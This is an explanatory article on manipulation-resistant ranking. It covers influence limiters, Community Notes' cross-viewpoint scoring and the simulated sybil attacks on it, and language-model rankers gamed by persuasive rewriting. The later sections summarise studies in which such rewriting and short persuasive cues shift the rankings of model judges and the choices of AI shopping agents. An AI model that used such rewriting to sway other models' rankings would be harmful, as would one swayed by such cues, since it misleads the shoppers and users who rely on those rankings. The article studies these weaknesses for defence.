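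In an invented example, the system scores each prediction by its squared error, counting a film the user likes as 1 and one the user dislikes as 0. Here c is 1, the difference in error between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one, and n is 100, so each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts a 50% chance that the user will like a film, and a new rater's opinion would raise this to 90%. If the user then disliked the film, the squared error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. That increase of 0.56 is more than the rater's allowance, so the system raises the prediction only to about 51%.

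If the user likes the film, the rater has helped slightly and gets more influence next time:

| Useful ratings so far | The prediction can rise from 50% to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 6 | 81% |
| 7 | 90% |

The allowance at first roughly doubles with each useful rating, so the rater reaches full influence after seven ratings. Guarding against 1,000 fakes instead of 100 would raise this to only eleven. Resnick and Sami prove more generally that the information the limiter discards from an honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c).

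They also prove that no (n, c)-robust method can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. An informed newcomer looks much like someone guessing at random until there are enough ratings to tell them apart. The amount of information the method must discard grows without limit as n does, so a recommender that could withstand unlimited sybil accounts would have to ignore honest people completely. This result is a companion to Cheng and Friedman's theorem about reputation.

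This loss falls on honest newcomers and anyone who would have benefited from their advice. An expert on Senegalese film starts with no more influence than a bot. The limiter also needs feedback from the person it serves, so it can learn little for someone who never rates anything.

The obvious way to game it is to build up influence with accurate ratings of uncontroversial items, then use that influence to promote a bad one. The bound allows this because it only keeps the harm from exceeding the earlier help by more than c/n. But squared error treats all items alike, and a user who got fifty slightly better film predictions may not think they make up for one scam. The bound also doesn't count a rating's effects on later predictions. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could easily foresee those effects, since recommenders typically use well-known algorithms.

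The case for the limiter is mathematical, and later work has extended it. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a system. Each honest user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users. These results show what is possible under the models' assumptions, but not how much ordinary users would notice the slow start.

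### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, requires notes to have support from people with different views. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system ranks notes, not the feed. It has been available worldwide since 2022, and Meta uses the same basic method. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can test the system in unusual detail.

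The system tries to explain each rating with this equation:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here r̂_un is the predicted rating of note n by user u. The average tendency to rate notes as helpful is μ, and i_u is how much more generous than average this user is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. The note's helpfulness, i_n, is the support that the other terms don't explain. X normally shows a note to everyone only if i_n is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

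The system learns all these numbers by minimising its prediction error, with a penalty for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) report in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on the helpfulness and generosity terms is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03). The system therefore attributes support to helpfulness only when shared viewpoints can't explain it.

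Suppose, ignoring the penalties, that μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone, and that half the raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and half 0.5. If the −0.5 side rates a note 1 and the other side rates it 0, the best fit is f_n = −1 and i_n = 0.2, so the note stays hidden. A thousand more ratings of 1 from the same side wouldn't change this, because the equation already predicts them. If both sides rate the note 1, i_n is 0.7 and the note appears.

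Buying votes from one side is therefore useless, but an operator could pose as both sides. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated this with X's published data. Their fake accounts first rated other notes as people with various viewpoints would, and then all supported the same target. The researchers calculated how many of the recent notes below a given score fewer than ten such ratings could push over the threshold:

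| Helpfulness score before the attack | Moderate fake viewpoints | Including extreme viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all hidden notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The simulated accounts had managed to adopt the viewpoints in the middle column. The 10.7% figure, which the researchers emphasise, assumes that an operator could also imitate more extreme users. Under either assumption, many borderline notes were vulnerable, though the worst ones were not.

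The study also found a flaw that can let a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is on the left and likes it. If someone even further left then rates it "not helpful", the equation can predict that people on the right would like it more, and the score goes up.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings would cost $30.50, including $30 for a month of phone service for ten accounts. This covers only the cost of beating the core formula. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and a note displayed because of manipulated ratings attracts more raters, who may vote it down. But if X didn't catch the accounts, an operator could reuse them on several notes, which would lower the cost per note.

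X has since added a defence that came out of this work. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors for, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. An operator can choose which notes to rate but not which accounts X asks. If X asked 1% of contributors about a note, the operator would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. That figure is an illustration from the cost model, not a measurement of the live defence. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they could fix the weakness but also have an interest in how serious it looks.

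People can also game the system by keeping helpful notes hidden. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12% of the raters, without coordinating, consistently voted down notes they thought were helpful, every helpful note stayed hidden and only unhelpful ones appeared.

The collapse was sudden because the system removes raters who often disagree with the final results. This filter worked well against a small group of bad raters, but when the group exceeded 12%, it changed the results so much that its members no longer seemed to disagree with them. The influence limiter avoids this problem by judging raters against the later ratings of the person it serves, which an attacker doesn't control.

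Since September 2022, new contributors have had to agree with enough final results before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may teach honest volunteers to predict the majority instead of giving their own view.

A real attack might need far fewer than 12% of raters, because a few people do most of the rating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of contributors supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active contributors are also the most politically polarised. When they deleted the ratings of the ten most active people, out of about 1.3 million, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (about 3%) disappeared. The test gave no evidence that those ten people were acting in bad faith.

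Requiring agreement delays notes and keeps many from appearing. Of the 1.85 million notes in the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 7.9% had helpful status and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, and by then most people who will see the post have already seen it. In their simulations with realistic numbers of ratings, the system hid more than 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

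Agreement doesn't always last, either. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that had appeared on posts between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status. Once a note was visible, people whose views resembled the writer's became more supportive and people with opposing views became more negative. This reaction can undo a real consensus as well as a fake one.

A feed that ranked every post this way would also have trouble with posts that only one group sees. For example, a chess club's announcement can be useful even if it doesn't appeal to people who dislike chess.

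### Letting a language model judge quality

The rules so far all learn from what people do. A platform could instead have a language model read each item and rank it by how good it seems. Fake likes and fake raters would then have no effect on that part of the score. But the model would be judging text written by the person who wants to rank highly. Sellers already rewrite text to score better with such models, which is called generative engine optimisation.

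In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) measured how much rewriting a product listing can raise its rank. They built a set of 13,746 detailed shopping requests, each with ten Amazon listings. For each of the 2,000 requests used as a test, a language model was given a single instruction to make one listing rank higher and rewrote it without seeing the request. Five of the seven rewriting models also ranked the ten listings before and after the change, so each judged its own rewrites as well as the others'. The table gives the average number of places gained.

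| Model that rewrote the listing | Average gain | Range across the five rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.57 | −0.20 to +1.12 |
| GPT-5 | +0.56 | +0.13 to +0.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.36 | +0.15 to +0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +0.26 | −0.26 to +1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.16 | −0.09 to +0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.03 | −0.27 to +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.36 | −0.49 to −0.07 |

A gain of half a place in ten is modest, but it takes only one sentence of instructions and no fake accounts. When GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, the best of fifteen popular tips for sellers gained just 0.14 places over the plain instruction, and most of the tips did worse than it. A program that kept revising its own instructions based on the results did considerably better, and it arrived at much the same style from different starting points. Sellers could presumably copy that style once someone found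 it.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods of raising an item's rank, using 729 products and documents. It scored each method by its normalised gain, which is 1 if an item moves from last place to first. The six strongest rewriting styles gained between 0.079 and 0.125, or roughly 0.7 to 1.1 places in a list of ten. Text strings optimised with full access to the ranking model's internals gained only 0.013 to 0.031 when the attacker didn't know the platform's instructions to the model. Trial and error against the live ranker gained the most. Keeping a model's weights secret would therefore protect a ranking less than one might expect, because persuasive rewriting doesn't require access to them.

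These numbers depend on the set-up. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites fell in the rankings in the first study but succeeded in the second, where the main ranker was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Nimase and colleagues found that changing the evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain fivefold. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the evidence that a general vulnerability exists is stronger than the evidence for its present size.

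Some of this rewriting helps shoppers rather than gaming the ranking. If a listing leaves out the width of a toaster's slots, for example, adding it helps shoppers choose better. Bagga and colleagues told the rewriting models to stay factual. When they also asked the rankers to flag misleading or manipulative listings, overt manipulation became a disadvantage, and they conclude that the remaining gains reflected better content.

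That is the most encouraging result in this area, but "better content" here means a better description of the same toaster. If only one seller rewrites a listing, that seller's toaster moves up the ranking even though the toaster itself hasn't improved. If every seller does it equally well, the order may end up about where it started, with shoppers a little better informed.

Filters for manipulative text catch some of the rest. In *GEO-Bench*, a language model acting as judge could tell edited text from the original for every method that worked well. But at the threshold needed to limit false alarms to 6% of untouched descriptions, trial-and-error search and several strong rewrites kept most of their gain. *SCI-Defense* (2026) has its judge separate facts from pressure. The judge should give a low manipulation score to a plain mention of one safety certificate and a high score to many endorsements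 from laboratories and experts. A judge that sees only the text still can't tell whether the certificate exists.

AI agents that shop or choose software for people have the same weakness. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier experiments with the ABxLab test system, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages shifted agents' choices by large and predictable amounts. A lower price is a good reason to choose a product, unlike a higher place on the page. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) examines praise that nobody can check, such as "world-class", in the directories where agents find tools. Warning the agents about sales language changed the behaviour of only one of five models. The study recommends randomising the order of tools, listing their capabilities in fixed fields and keeping such language away from agents when they choose.

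Ranking items by having a model read their content, instead of by engagement, therefore makes one kind of gaming harder and another much easier. A seller needs other people's accounts to fake engagement but can influence the model with text alone, and the same models that do the ranking can write that text. In the CHASE simulation, repeated rewriting weakened the link between rank and quality, which suggests that the problem may grow as creators keep adapting.

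A model's assessment of a post may work better as a small part of the score. Li and Gao combined their gate with a simple text classifier that estimated whether a tweet was misleading. At full weight, the classifier undid the gate's effect on posts that relied on likes and reposts, but at a low weight it demoted misleading tweets more than others and preserved most of the gate's effect. They trained and tested the classifier on only 400 rated tweets, so the result is promising but tentative.

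### What each rule leaves to fake

| Rule | What someone has to fake | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on replies and quotes | Replies, or a post that provokes real ones | Posts people enjoy or share in silence | Simulation by Li and Gao, without creators who adapt |
| Influence limiter | A record of ratings that helped the person receiving recommendations | Honest newcomers | Proofs by Resnick and Sami |
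| Agreement across groups | Raters with histories on both sides | Readers who wait, and good notes that never get enough ratings | A live system, with simulated attacks by Selvam and colleagues and Truong and colleagues |
| Judgment by a language model | Persuasive text | Sellers who write plainly, and shoppers who trust the order | Experiments by Bagga and colleagues and Nimase and colleagues |

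The influence limiter has the clearest guarantee but has been tested the least in practice. Cross-group agreement has been used for years, and its list of known weaknesses is growing. X has fixed some of them because outsiders could find them.

The rules also suit different problems, and a platform could combine them. It could use a limiter to decide whose replies the ranking learns from, so that a thousand new chatbot accounts replying in bulk would barely change its predictions. The limiter would not reduce ragebait, because the people who reply to it are real and many have long histories. To deal with ragebait, a platform would do better to ask a random sample of viewers whether they were glad to have seen the post, and to look for agreement between people who usually differ. A post that one side enjoys and the other only argues with would fail that test, even if it got plenty of replies.
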